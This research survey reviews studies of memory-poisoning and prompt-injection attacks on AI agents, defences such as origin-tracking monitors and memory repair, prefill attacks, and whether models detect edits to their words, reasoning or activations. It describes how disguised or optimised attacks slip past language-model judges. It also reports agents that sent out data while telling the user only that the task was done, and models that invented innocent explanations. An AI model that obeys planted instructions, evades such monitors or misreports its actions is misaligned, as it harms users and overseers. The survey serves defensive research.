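Four of the systems stored nearly every instruction, at least in part. Mem0 stored fewer, possibly because it extracts facts from a session and discards the rest. The systems differed more in what they retrieved than in what they stored. Graphiti often stored the instruction but retrieved only brief facts that left it out.

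When the harmful instructions were plain, the agent carried them out in at most about a quarter of the tasks where its memory returned them. Revising the wording raised this share from 24% to 64% for Letta, though Letta retrieved the instructions only slightly more often.

A test that covered only the task in which the agent first read the instruction could also make the revised version seem less dangerous. With Mem0, the agent carried out the plain instruction in 21% of these first tasks and the revised one in only 10%. In later tasks, it carried out the plain instruction 8% of the time and the revised one 21% of the time.

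A fuller memory reduced the danger in another test, where each agent started with a history of about 48 harmless conversations and then worked on a mixture of task types. Agents using Letta never carried out the instruction in a later task. Agents using Memora did so in only 5% of later tasks, but 45% of their runs contained at least one such task.

### Do agents tell the user?

MemoryDojo measures what agents do with a planted instruction, not whether they recognise or report it. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) sorts successful injections by whether the agent's final answer reveals them. In *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026), one attack on a frontier model succeeded. The agent sent out the data but told the user only that the requested task was complete. A single case can't show how often this happens.

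*When AI Finds Hidden Messages, Does It Report?* (Guey, Jahangir and colleagues, 2026) tested reporting more directly. Four models had to look up simple facts, such as whether a booking was active, in records that contained a message addressed to another AI. Some messages asked for something harmful, such as cancelling the booking and hiding the change. Every agent had a general warning that source content was evidence and could not change the user's task. In half of the sessions, the user also asked to be told about messages addressed to other AI agents.

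| Harmful message | Reported with the general warning only | Reported when the user had asked |
|---|---|---|
| In plain text | 16 of 128 | 127 of 128 |
| In a simple letter cipher | 0 of 128 | 70 of 128 |

These figures count only reports that identified another AI as the recipient. On a looser count, agents given only the general warning mentioned 36 of the 128 plain-text messages, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 accounted for 29 of these. GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned none of its 32 but reported all 32 when asked, and did the same with the harmful messages in cipher. The figure of 70 is low partly because the provider's filter stopped many of Claude's encoded-message sessions.

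The agents rarely obeyed the messages. Only 6 of the 512 sessions with a harmful message had a harmful outcome. Agents also sometimes understood a message but didn't tell the user about it. Records show this in 11 plain-text sessions, including some with harmless messages. Models also rarely mention edits to earlier parts of a conversation. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found that fewer than 1% of their replies mentioned tampering unprompted.

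An agent that silently ignores a hostile message protects the current task, but the user doesn't learn that the source is compromised, and another agent may read it later. An instruction to report such messages takes one sentence and seems well worth adding. But Guey and colleagues' agents were reading the message itself, and an agent that reads its own paraphrase weeks later may see nothing to report.

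### Why reading the note can fail

A designer can instead use a separate detector to check every note. Torres and colleagues combined a stricter policy on what the agent saves with a screen that checks each note when the agent retrieves it. They report that this greatly reduced successful attacks with little loss of usefulness.

Some poisoned notes, however, contain nothing suspicious. A true message about a colleague's new address and a false one may differ only in the address. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* that notes with hidden triggers look the same as normal ones until something activates them. The judge may be a different model from the agent, but if it reads the same text without knowing where the text came from, it lacks the same evidence.

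Louck tested whether a better threshold would help. A language model rated each note's maliciousness from 0 to 100, and the system blocked notes that reached a chosen score. The attacks disguised their origin, for instance by paraphrasing.

| Blocking threshold | Attacks that still succeeded | Legitimate actions that still went through |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 4% | 33% |
| 20 | 19% | 85% |
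| 75 | 26% | 100% |
| 100 | 56% | 100% |

No threshold stopped every attack without also blocking every legitimate action. The test used only 81 attacks and 27 legitimate actions, so the exact percentages are uncertain. A stronger judge might do better on notes with subtle clues, but it couldn't detect an attack if the text contained no clues.

### Tracking origin and limiting authority

Louck proposes recording where each note came from and restricting what it can authorise. A monitor outside the model labels each note by the channel through which it arrived (the user, a trusted tool, the agent itself or an outside source), regardless of its wording. Anything the agent derives from outside material inherits the lowest level of trust, however harmless the new text looks.

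In the backup example, the monitor labels the web page as untrusted, and the agent's note inherits that label. When the agent retrieves the note weeks later and tries to send the customer list, the monitor finds that the destination address came from an untrusted source. It blocks the message unless two independent trusted sources confirm the address or the user approves this particular action. Several web pages repeating the address would not count as confirmation. The note therefore cannot trigger the transfer, even if it stays in memory and the agent never recognises the corruption.

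Louck compared this with other defences on eight models. "Disguised" attacks hid their origin by having the agent paraphrase the text, having a trusted tool repeat it, or planting several items that seemed to agree.

| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Disguised attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Judging how trustworthy the content looks | 0% | 68% |
| Tracing which items a note came from | 0% | 47% |
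| Origin labels that rewriting cannot remove | 0% | 0% |

Tracing failed because a paraphrase can break the recorded link between a note and its source, and a trusted tool can repeat an attacker's text. With permanent labels, every legitimate action with independent confirmation still went through. Unconfirmed actions based on outside information required the user's approval. In a related test, removing the option of independent confirmation reduced task completion from 96% to 77%. Louck also proved that the rule holds in all 3,270 reachable states of a small formal model of the system.

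The proof assumes the labels are correct. If an attacker takes over a trusted tool, the monitor will label its output as trusted, which is why the rule requires two independent sources. The monitor restricts only consequential actions, such as payments or data transfers, so a poisoned note can still bias the agent's advice. Shen and colleagues point out that it also can't detect an outdated note that the user really did write. Detecting one requires a separate check on whether the note is still valid.

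Frequent approval requests could also weaken the protection if users start accepting them automatically. Louck's tests measured when the system required approval, not whether people gave it wisely.

### Repairing memory afterwards

A blocked note remains in memory, where it can still influence answers. Liu and colleagues developed DREAM, a method that gradually reduces the influence of suspicious notes. Memory systems often represent each note as a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and retrieve the notes whose embeddings are closest to that of the user's query. DREAM adds a little random noise to every embedding and measures how stable the note is. Earlier research found that poisoned notes tend to be unusually fragile under such changes.

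Notes with scores well below the average become suspects. Each note has a weight *w* between 0 and 1, which multiplies its similarity to the query during retrieval. In each repair cycle, DREAM updates a suspect's weight as follows:

*w*ₜ₊₁ = *w*ₜ exp(−*λ*)

The decay rate *λ* is higher for more suspicious notes and lower for those that have been useful before. Suppose a poisoned note starts with a weight of 1 and *λ* is 0.5 per cycle. After five cycles, its weight is 0.08, so even a similarity of 0.9 gives a retrieval score of only 0.07. An ordinary note with a similarity of 0.6 and full weight would outrank it. A harmless note that DREAM wrongly treats as suspicious can recover, which would be impossible if it had been deleted.

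DREAM reduced the success of attacks with hidden triggers by over 95% in tests on a medical-records agent. It assumes that only a small share of the notes are poisoned. If most were poisoned, they would dominate the average, and the healthy notes might look abnormal. A poisoned note that is useful until its trigger appears could also be kept because of its past usefulness.

When an agent acts on a planted instruction, it may save a new note that repeats it, which makes the memory harder to repair. In the MemoryDojo tests with A-MEM, such later copies or rewritten notes were involved in 40% of the tasks where memory returned a plain instruction and 63% of those where it returned a revised one. Removing only the original note would therefore leave much of the planted content in place. A record of each note's sources could help to find the copies, unless paraphrasing had broken the links.

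### Attackers who adapt

A defence that stops a fixed set of attacks may fail once attackers can study it. Pulipaka and colleagues found that some defences reduced the storage of false memories but were still unreliable when attackers adapted or the model changed.

Attackers can also exploit compaction. Chen showed that text in a tool result could make a summary omit one of the user's rules. One model completely resisted the first version of this attack, but broke the rules in 65% of runs after Chen optimised the text. Adding the rules back after each summary kept violations at 0% in the main tests, with and without the original attacks. However, Chen found cases where simple versions of this defence fail.

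Louck gave some attackers full knowledge of the origin-tracking system, and they included forged confirmations in their text. None of the 4,032 attacks, including simpler ones, succeeded. A language-model detector let through 6.5% of the blatant attacks, 12.2% of the disguised ones and 12.9% of those by attackers who knew about origin tracking. With GPT-5 as the judge, the detector flagged nothing. The forged confirmations failed against origin tracking because they carried the same untrusted label as the rest of the text. The test shows that rewording does not work against this defence, but it does not show that the monitor is impossible to compromise, because attackers were not allowed to forge the labels.

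Test software can also distort these figures. One evaluation reported a 62.8% attack success rate for the small model Llama 3.1 8B. According to *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, the rate fell to 0% after the researchers corrected the software, which had failed to deliver some attacks and scored the results too loosely. The model read the planted instructions in 41 of 43 corrected tests and followed none of them.

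Some defences learn new rules from observed attacks, and attackers can exploit this. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) shows that an attacker can cause such a defence to save a rule that blocks the original attack but also stops the agent from doing legitimate work.

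## Can a language model tell that its own words or reasoning were altered?

A language model has no separate record of what it wrote. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token from the text so far, and the software picks one token and adds it to the text. Nothing marks who chose a token, so if someone swaps a word in a half-finished reply, the model reads the new word in place of its own. The software often keeps activations from earlier steps to save time, but it could recompute them from the same text, so they don't show who wrote it either.

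*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) illustrates this with a guessing game. Researchers showed a model ten numbered options, told it to choose one secretly and had it answer "DONE". Every run contained the same text, so the model was in the same state each time and had not settled on an option. When the researchers wrote a choice into the text and labelled it secret, the model gave that option about 99.9% of its answer probability. In this game, the model could recover a choice only if the text contained one, though this doesn't prove that a model can never keep a hidden choice.

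### Surprise as a clue

A model can still compare a word with what it would probably have written. The *surprisal* of a token measures how unexpected it is:

*s* = −ln *p*

Here *p* is the probability the model gave that token, based on all the text before it. Suppose a model has written "The capital of France is" and gives "Paris" a probability of 0.98, "located" 0.01 and "scarf" one in ten million. Their surprisals are 0.02, 4.6 and 16.1 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). A planted "scarf" would stand out, but a planted "located" would be very weak evidence of an edit, because the model would write that word once in every hundred attempts anyway. The more closely an edit resembles what the model would have written, the less surprisal helps to detect it.

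A related measure, *entropy*, is the average surprisal of the next token, weighted by the probabilities the model assigns. It is close to zero when one token is almost certain and 0.69 when two are equally likely. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, had five chat models read answers to the same 20 questions and measured the entropy of their predictions. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on those of any other model. This difference was greater in larger models and almost absent in models of about two billion parameters. A version of Llama that had not yet been trained as an assistant didn't show it.

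A model's predictions can therefore depend on whether it wrote the text, even though nothing labels the text's source. But the model may not be able to report whether it wrote the text.

### Registering a swapped word and reporting it

In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) changed words while 19 open-weight models, with roughly 2 to 72 billion parameters, answered factual questions such as what the capital of Australia is. Whenever a model wrote "the", software replaced it with an unrelated word or phrase before the model continued. The replacements were 100 everyday nouns, such as "canoe", and the phrase "Mandela effect", a name for false memories that many people share. Each of the 100 questions was run once with each replacement, for 10,100 trials per model. Three of the 19 models then judged all the replies by majority vote.

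Cetoli measured surprisal over the eight tokens after each swap, leaving out the planted word, and compared it with the average for an untouched answer. Surprisal was higher after the swap in all 19 models, by 0.06 to 0.54 nats. The models always picked their most probable token, so higher surprisal means they were less sure of their own next words. An increase of 0.54 nats means those words were typically about 42% less probable. The table shows five of the models.

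| Model | Rise in surprisal (nats) | Flagged an odd word | Became incoherent or fixated on it | Still gave the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.54 | 13% | 97% | 12% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.40 | 3% | 82% | 28% |
| Phi-4 | 0.30 | 1% | 62% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.18 | 46% | 76% | 48% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 0.06 | 1% | 79% | 36% |

Individual models flagged the out-of-place word in 1% to 46% of their replies. The models with the largest rise in surprisal did not flag it most often, and larger models were not clearly better at flagging it. Under 0.1% of all replies said that a word had been substituted, and no model exceeded 1.3%. Planting the phrase "Mandela effect" as a hint raised flagging from 16% to 22%, but it also raised the share of incoherent replies from 78% to 89%.

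The rise in surprisal is weak evidence of self-monitoring. Any system that predicts text will probably become less certain after a nonsensical word, whoever wrote it, and Cetoli did not test the same swaps in text the model had not written. The comparison between altered and unaltered answers is also rough, because the two soon differ in more than the swapped words.

Asvin G. and Lindsey found more direct evidence that registering and reporting are separate processes. They asked Llama-3.1-70B to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, but started its reply with "Haggis is". Afterwards, they asked the model whether someone had prefilled the start of its reply. Across five topics, it gave "prefilled" a probability of 56–99%. They then replaced the stored activations for the user's question with those for a question specifically about haggis. The probability fell below 1% for four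 topics and to 16% for the fifth.

This worked even if the researchers made the replacement after the model had finished its answer. The model therefore seems to compare its reply with what the question would have led it to write, and only when it needs to give a verdict. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 similarly disowned a prefilled "bread" unless researchers had also inserted the concept into its earlier activations. In the Llama experiment, changing only the part of the activations that tracks surprise and entropy did not change the verdict, while changing everything else reproduced the full effect. A model can thus become less certain after an inserted word without that uncertainty affecting its report.

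### Noticing and naming the cause

When the models in Cetoli's test did comment on a planted word, they usually gave a false but innocent explanation. Gemma 3 27B, whose reply mentioned scarves repeatedly, said "I was trying to be playful". Qwen2.5-72B apologised for "Rowboat" and said it had meant to write "That's all!" Qwen2.5-14B attributed the "doormat" in its own sentence to a typo by the user.

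Some of the rare replies counted as naming the substitution did not identify it correctly. One said the swap was in the user's question. Another said only that "hammock" should be replaced with "Sunday" in a list of the days of the week, without explaining what had gone wrong.

A typo is a reasonable guess, because a slip by the model and a swap by an outsider can leave the same text. Claiming to have been playful is worse, since the model has no evidence that it intended this. In an agent, that claim could do harm if an operator believed it, treated the odd output as a quirk and left the fault in place.

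The design also made it harder for models to give the true explanation, because the software kept replacing "the" while they were commenting on the problem. One ended up writing that "Lantern is replaced with lantern". Cetoli reduced this problem by leaving "the" alone when it came directly after a quotation mark. The test was also limited to models small enough to run on a single graphics card, some of them compressed, and the default settings may have left their reasoning modes off. It used only one trigger word, and no human checked the judges' labels.

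People make up explanations too. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI answers and then justify their choice. On four trials per person, the next page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. They noticed 9% of these swaps, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected answer.

Wu then told 15 language models, in a neutral tone, that they had preferred the answer they had actually rejected. Nine of them accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, because their earlier reply was still in the context and contradicted it. But when that reply gave only the choice, without any reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, even though its original choice was still in the context. Three other models also became significantly easier to mislead, while six still rejected the false claim almost every time.

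### Edited reasoning, with and without a warning

Edits to a model's reasoning matter more than edits to the word "the", because a changed step can alter what an agent does next. In an informal 2025 study, Cywiński and colleagues found that two models rarely flagged edits to their chains of thought, though they were more likely to notice edits that contradicted their instructions or affected a decision. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) at Johns Hopkins University followed this up in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, which tested four open-weight models: gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B. The researchers edited half of the chains of thought on three sets of exam questions, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

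Without a warning, the models detected changes no better than chance. They did not comment even when researchers had deleted the second half of their reasoning or replaced all of it with another model's. When warned that someone might have made changes, they were generally only modestly more accurate than chance, and often the difference was not statistically significant. They usually did no better when asked to look for edits while still reasoning than when they judged finished reasoning.

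The models did best when the edit was absurd. Several pointed out a sentence about the Amazon rainforest that had been inserted into an unrelated problem. When the inserted sentence was relevant to the problem but didn't follow from the previous step, accuracy fell well below chance. An attacker, or a fault that garbles an agent's notes, is more likely to produce an on-topic edit.

Napa and colleagues also told the models what kind of edit had been made and asked them to find it. On general-knowledge questions, the models located the inserted irrelevant sentence in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases. They located a deleted or paraphrased step in only a few percent of cases. The few successes relied on visible irregularities. Kimi K2.5, for example, noticed that its reasoning went through answer options A to G and then jumped to I.

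In the main comparison, none of the four models found edits to its own reasoning significantly more easily than edits to another model's. If models knew their own reasoning especially well, they should have done better on it. Napa and colleagues conclude that the models were using a general ability to spot odd reasoning. This doesn't contradict the entropy results, since a model's predictions can differ on its own text without making it better at explicitly judging whether that text was altered. The two studies also used different models, and one examined answers while the other examined reasoning.

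A model that doesn't report an edit may still recover from it. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) disrupted the reasoning of nine open-weight models with random characters, Wikipedia text, false facts and wrong steps. In most cases the models still reached the right answer almost every time. They often recovered after short expressions of doubt such as "wait" or "let me check", but some disruptions more than tripled the length of the reasoning.

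Paraphrasing the reasoning without changing its content instead led the models to express less doubt afterwards and give fewer correct answers. Edits that read smoothly may therefore be harder to recover from than obvious damage.

Every model had already solved all of these problems without interference, so recovery is probably less reliable on harder work. When a model recovers without mentioning the tampering, the user also doesn't find out about it, just as when agents ignored hostile messages without reporting them.

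### Frontier models

Most of these experiments leave out the strongest commercial models, because their providers don't let outsiders write into the hidden reasoning. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* comes closest to covering them. The researchers asked models about harmless preferences, such as indie or blockbuster games, and kept only the questions that a model answered consistently across seven phrasings. They inserted words arguing for one option into the model's visible thinking, the start of its answer or an earlier reply, then asked whether the model had written everything itself.

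Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9–35% of prefills that went against its preferences, depending on where they appeared, and never flagged its own text as someone else's. Its balanced accuracy for edits to its thinking was 67.6%. A model that detected 85% of edits but flagged half of its own replies would get about the same score and be far less useful as an alarm. With the most favourable prompt, Opus 4.5 detected 95% of the edits to its thinking. Warnings given before the model replied also increased detection, but they caused more false alarms.

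Detecting a prefill and resisting it often came apart. The table shows how often Opus 4.5 did only one of the two.

| Where the planted words appeared | Detected them but followed them anyway | Went back to its own preference without detecting them |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| Thinking | 11% | 25% |
| An earlier reply | 4% | 28% |

An unfamiliar writing style mainly affected whether Claude models detected a prefill, while a preference unlike their own mainly affected whether they resisted it. A model that returns to its usual answer may be following a strong habit without recognising that anyone interfered.

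In longer agent tasks, models often relied on superficial clues. Some were more likely to claim a programming task as their own work if it had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned hidden formatting tags that the test software had added by accident, and removing the tags changed the results. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly everything in one set of programming tasks, including most of the successful work it had done. In another test, Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of transcripts that showed an AI behaving badly. But the researchers had no examples of Opus 4.5 itself behaving that way, so they could not measure how often it would wrongly disown its own transcripts.

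The most controlled comparison used the same conversations for 14 models and replaced single replies with text from another source. When the models were asked directly whether the words were their own, Opus 4.6 did best, with an AUROC of 0.80. Only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 remarked on replaced replies without being asked, and they did so rarely. An agent in the middle of a task would normally have to notice unprompted.

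### Recognition or refusal?

A model may also disown a reply because it disapproves of the content. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) studied prefill attacks, which start a model's reply with words agreeing to a harmful request and often lead the model to comply. They tested ten open-weight models on 1,085 harmful requests and then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" When the prefill had changed whether the model refused, the models said they had intended an average of 25.3% of the prefilled replies.

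A model might claim or disown every reply, so Nguyen and colleagues subtracted the share of prefilled replies that a model claimed as its own from the share of untouched replies that it claimed. Qwen3-14B had the largest gap, claiming about 87% of its untouched replies and 13% of the prefilled ones. Models with three or four billion parameters had almost no gap, or claimed a larger share of the prefilled replies than of the untouched ones.

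When models disowned a reply, they mostly gave reasons related to safety or intent. About half of the Llama models' explanations cited a breach of policy, and about half of the Gemma models' cited a failure of their safety protocols. To test whether refusal was involved, the researchers removed an activation pattern linked to refusing harmful requests from six models. The gap shrank to within six percentage points of zero in all six. Removing a random pattern also narrowed the gap in several models, so refusal may not fully explain it.

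When the prefill was harmless and on an unrelated subject, the gap almost disappeared for the Qwen models, which suggests that they had been reacting to harmful content rather than to text they hadn't written. For two Gemma models, the gap was at least as large as before. If agents behaved like the Qwen models, they would not notice a planted step with harmless wording, such as a wrong account number.

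The models' answers also depended on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked, "Did anyone tamper with your response?", the three larger Qwen models almost always answered no, with or without a prefill. Qwen3-14B could therefore answer that a reply was unintended and still answer that no one had tampered with it.

### Training models to disown prefills

Nguyen and colleagues used three methods to train nine models to claim their own replies and disown prefilled ones. On requests held out of training, all six models with at least eight billion parameters showed a wider gap between how often they claimed their own replies and how often they claimed prefilled ones. This was mainly because they claimed more of their own replies rather than disowning more prefilled ones.

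The improvement depended on the question used in training. Llama-3.1-8B's gap on the tampering question shrank from 12.7 percentage points to between 0 and 5.3. Training also made most models more likely to comply with the prefill. One method raised the success rate of attacks on Gemma-3-27B by 28.6 points. This is likely because a model uses the same weights to continue a reply and to answer questions about it, so training that changes one can change the other. Nguyen and colleagues recommend screening outputs with an independent safeguard where harm is possible.

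Better detection can also make safety tests less reliable. Evaluators use prefills to put a model into situations it seldom reaches by itself, such as halfway through a harmful plan, and then watch whether it continues. A model that recognises the prefill might behave better than it would in real use. Napa and colleagues raise the same concern about edited reasoning, and *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* recommends that developers measure a model's ability to detect prefills before release.

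The software around a model could detect most of this tampering without any such trade-off. It can save every token as the model produces it and compare the saved copy with the text it later sends back to the model. This requires no judgement about style, surprise or harm, and would reveal a change to one minor word as easily as a rewritten argument, as long as whoever changed the text could not also change the copy.

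## Can a language model detect a disturbance in its own internal activity?

Comparing a reply with a saved copy can reveal an edit to a model's words, but not a fault that changes its calculations without changing its text. Someone who suspects such a fault could ask the model, but there is some reason to doubt its answer. Cetoli's planted words made all 19 models less certain of what came next, yet almost none reported the swap. Still, experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that models can report some internal disturbances better than chance, mainly when researchers warn them and ask directly.

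### Changing the numbers but not the text

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Between layers, the token's activations are a long list of numbers. Researchers with access to the model can change these numbers in several ways. The table shows three such changes to a list of only four numbers, (2, −1, 4, 3).

| Method | What researchers do | Example result |
|---|---|---|
| Concept injection | Add a list that represents an idea, here (0.5, 0, −1, 1), multiplied by a strength of 2 | (3, −1, 2, 5) |
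| Gaussian noise | Add a random amount to each number, zero on average | (2.2, −1.1, 3.7, 3.1) |
| Dropout | Set a random share of the numbers to zero, here half, and scale up the rest to compensate | (4, 0, 8, 0) |

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey found the list of numbers that represents a concept such as bread by recording a model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average activations for other words. Adding a large enough multiple of this difference to the model's activations makes it talk about bread.

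When a user asks a model whether its thinking seems confused, nobody can easily check the answer. Researchers can check it when they cause the disturbance themselves. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) uses pairs of runs with identical text, so the text can't give the answer away. In one run, the researchers add a concept to the model's internal activity at one of ten labelled words, and in the other they add nothing. The model must name the affected word or answer "none". The researchers know whether and where they disturbed the model, so they can count hits and false alarms.

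A model may detect a disturbance without being able to say anything more about it. Ferrara (2026, *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*) therefore asks separately whether the computation changed, how sure the model is, where the change occurred, what kind of thing changed, and what the change removed.

### Injected "thoughts"

Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, told Claude models that someone could inject "thoughts" into their activations, then asked whether they detected one and what it was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model replied coherently, reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and identified the concept correctly. The order matters because a model that had already mentioned the concept could infer the injection by reading its own reply.

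Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time when the injection was at the best strength and in the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. It raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, but its true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. At that rate, false alarms would far outnumber hits if disturbances were rare.

The model usually missed weak injections, and strong ones overwhelmed it, leaving it unable to report the injection. With a strong injection of "dust", for example, it reported seeing a speck of dust. In one failed trial with the concept "ocean", the model denied detecting anything but added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Random directions were harder to detect than concepts. They had to be larger before the model noticed any, and even then it noticed only 9 in 100.

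The warning helped considerably. When Lindsey left it out and asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", an injection raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 replies suggested the model had recognised what was happening.

A disturbance can also make a model's self-diagnosis wrong. As the prefilled "bread" example showed, Claude was more likely to accept a prefilled word as its own if Lindsey had injected the matching concept into its activations before that word. It sometimes made up a reason for having chosen the word. Injecting the concept after the word did not have this effect. A fault in earlier activations could therefore lead a model to accept a word it didn't choose as intentional.

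The prefill effect was strongest just over halfway through the model, in a different layer from the one that worked best for detecting injections. Lindsey takes this as a sign that models have several narrow mechanisms for such judgements, not one general monitor.

### A default answer of no

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) investigates how open-weight models, mainly Gemma 3 27B, produce these reports. It identifies groups of activations, called "gates", that make the model deny detecting anything. Other activations, in layers soon after the injection, respond to the disturbance and suppress the gates. These early activations differ from concept to concept, but they act on a common set of gates.

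This ability comes from the later stages of training. Before Gemma was trained as an assistant, it reported an injection in 42% of trials without one and in about 40% of trials with one, so its answers were no better than guessing. In another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, false alarms fell to almost zero only after *preference optimisation*, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies. Training on good replies alone did not have this effect.

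Assistants also learn to deny having thoughts, which seems to keep them from reporting some of what they can detect. When Macar and colleagues removed an activation pattern linked to refusals, Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while its false alarm rate rose from zero to 7.3%. A small trained addition to the activations raised detection by 75 percentage points on new concepts without meaningfully increasing false alarms.

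*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found the same pattern in two much larger models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Even when these models denied an injection, the odds of "yes" over "no" in their middle layers were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than in runs without an injection. Later layers then suppressed the "yes". A model can therefore score poorly on a question about injections even when it has information about them.

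### Noise and dropout

Injecting a concept into a model pushes it to talk about that concept, which makes its reports hard to interpret. For example, a model may claim to detect a thought about bread only because the injection makes it more likely to mention bread. Random noise avoids this problem because it has no subject for the model to talk about. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models with 8 to 36 billion parameters. They disturbed the activations for one sentence of ordinary text and asked the models multiple-choice questions about the disturbance.

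| Question | Without a disturbance | With a strong enough disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these two sentences was perturbed? | About 50% by guessing, for most models | About 80% or more correct for every model, and 100% for most |
| Was a perturbation applied to this sentence? | "Yes" at most 12.6% of the time | For most models, "yes" at least 66% of the time for dropout and 95.9% for noise |

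Most models answered yes more often as the disturbance grew stronger, but Olmo3.1-32B rarely answered yes. Fornasiere and colleagues traced this to preference optimisation, which had made the model less likely to answer yes in uncertain cases without making it less sensitive to the disturbance.

To test whether the models simply chose whichever sentence the disturbance made more prominent, Fornasiere and colleagues disturbed one of two sentences and asked an easy question about the sentences' content, such as which one was about animals. In the main tests, they used only disturbance strengths at which a model still answered at least 95% of these questions correctly. For most models, they also ruled out that the disturbed sentence just seemed less probable.

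The models were much worse at naming the kind of disturbance. Only Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B became better at telling noise from dropout as the disturbance grew stronger, though most of the others could learn the difference from examples in the prompt. Fornasiere and colleagues warn that a model that recognises dropout might work out that it is in training and behave differently, because developers sometimes use dropout during training but switch it off afterwards.

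A false alarm rate of 12.6% is also too high for a monitor that checks every sentence, because it would produce about 13 false alarms in an undisturbed document of 100 sentences.

### How much does locating a disturbance prove?

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) asked in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* whether locating a disturbance requires much insight. They disturbed OLMo 3 32B's internal activity on one of nine sentences, then trained a simple classifier, or *probe*, to identify that sentence from the model's activations just before it answered. Guessing would be right 11.1% of the time.

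| Stage of training | Probe correct | Model's own answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The probe also did better than chance on an untrained network with random weights, at 37.2% accuracy. A disturbance evidently leaves a trace that is easy to find, and the model only has to learn to turn it into an answer. Success at this task is therefore weak evidence that a model could explain its reasoning or report subtler faults.

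The accuracy of the model's own report also depended heavily on which layer the researchers disturbed. It was 89.6% for the first layer, but 37.7% for a disturbance of the same relative strength six layers later.

The probe's results are encouraging for fault detection because a separate monitor that reads activations can find a disturbance that the model fails to report. Yang and colleagues' classifier similarly recognised false calculations that agents went on to use. But Rubin and colleagues trained each probe on 288 labelled examples of the disturbance it had to find, and an operator usually has no such examples of a fault that hasn't happened yet.

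### Returning to the subject

A model might also correct the effects of a disturbance without being asked about it. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday and academic subjects. While a model wrote its answer, they kept adding an unrelated concept to its activations, a technique called *steering*. They adjusted the strength so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 for relevance.

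In one case, Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain how to calculate probability while the steering pushed it towards the topic of body positions. It began to write about standing, sitting and lying, then broke off with "Wait, I made a mistake!" and started again. Another AI model scored the first attempt 0 and the second 75. The steering was still active during the second attempt, which included an out-of-place reference to a law of optics.

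Such recoveries were rare. Llama-3.3-70B restarted and improved in 3.8% of steered replies, and the other four models, all smaller, did so in less than 1%. McKenzie and colleagues then told the models in the prompt to stop and get back on track if they noticed themselves going off topic.

| Llama-3.3-70B under steering | Ordinary prompt | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Restarted | 7.4% | 31.7% |
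| Restarted and improved | 3.8% | 14.8% |
| Share of restarts that led to improvement | About 51% | About 47% |

The instruction made the model restart more than four times as often, but its restarts were no more likely to succeed. Training a smaller Llama model on examples of self-correction had a similar effect. The count includes only explicit restarts, so it misses replies that drifted back to the subject without one.

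McKenzie and colleagues found that most of these restarts can be explained by the model reading its own off-topic text, rather than monitoring its internal activity. They took the off-topic openings of replies that Llama had later corrected, put them at the start of new replies and let the model continue without steering. It restarted in 7–13.5% of cases, compared with 2–3% in a matched test with steering. About 95% of the restarts without steering led to a better answer, compared with about 50% of those with steering. Steering therefore made corrections rarer and less successful.

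Having on-topic text to read explains only about half of the improvement in Llama's writing after it corrects itself and restarts. McKenzie and colleagues scored the relevance of its writing out of 100 in three situations, all with the steering still on. It scored 8.7 when it started from nothing, 30.4 when it continued an on-topic passage written without steering, and 54.5 after its own correction. The other half of the improvement may arise because the model's own corrective wording is a better guide than an ordinary passage, or because correcting itself engages other internal processes.

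Some of the model's internal activity contributes to the restarts. When researchers switched off 26 activation patterns associated with on-topic and off-topic text, the rate of successful restarts fell from 3.8% to 2.8%. Switching off random patterns did not reduce the rate.

A model that has to read its output to catch an error can correct it only after producing it. That may not matter in an explanation, where the user can ignore the first attempt, but an agent's off-topic text could be a command that the harness has already carried out. Resistance to steering can also work against developers, who sometimes use steering to make a model safer, because the model cannot distinguish helpful steering from hostile steering.

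### Knowing the right answer and writing the wrong one

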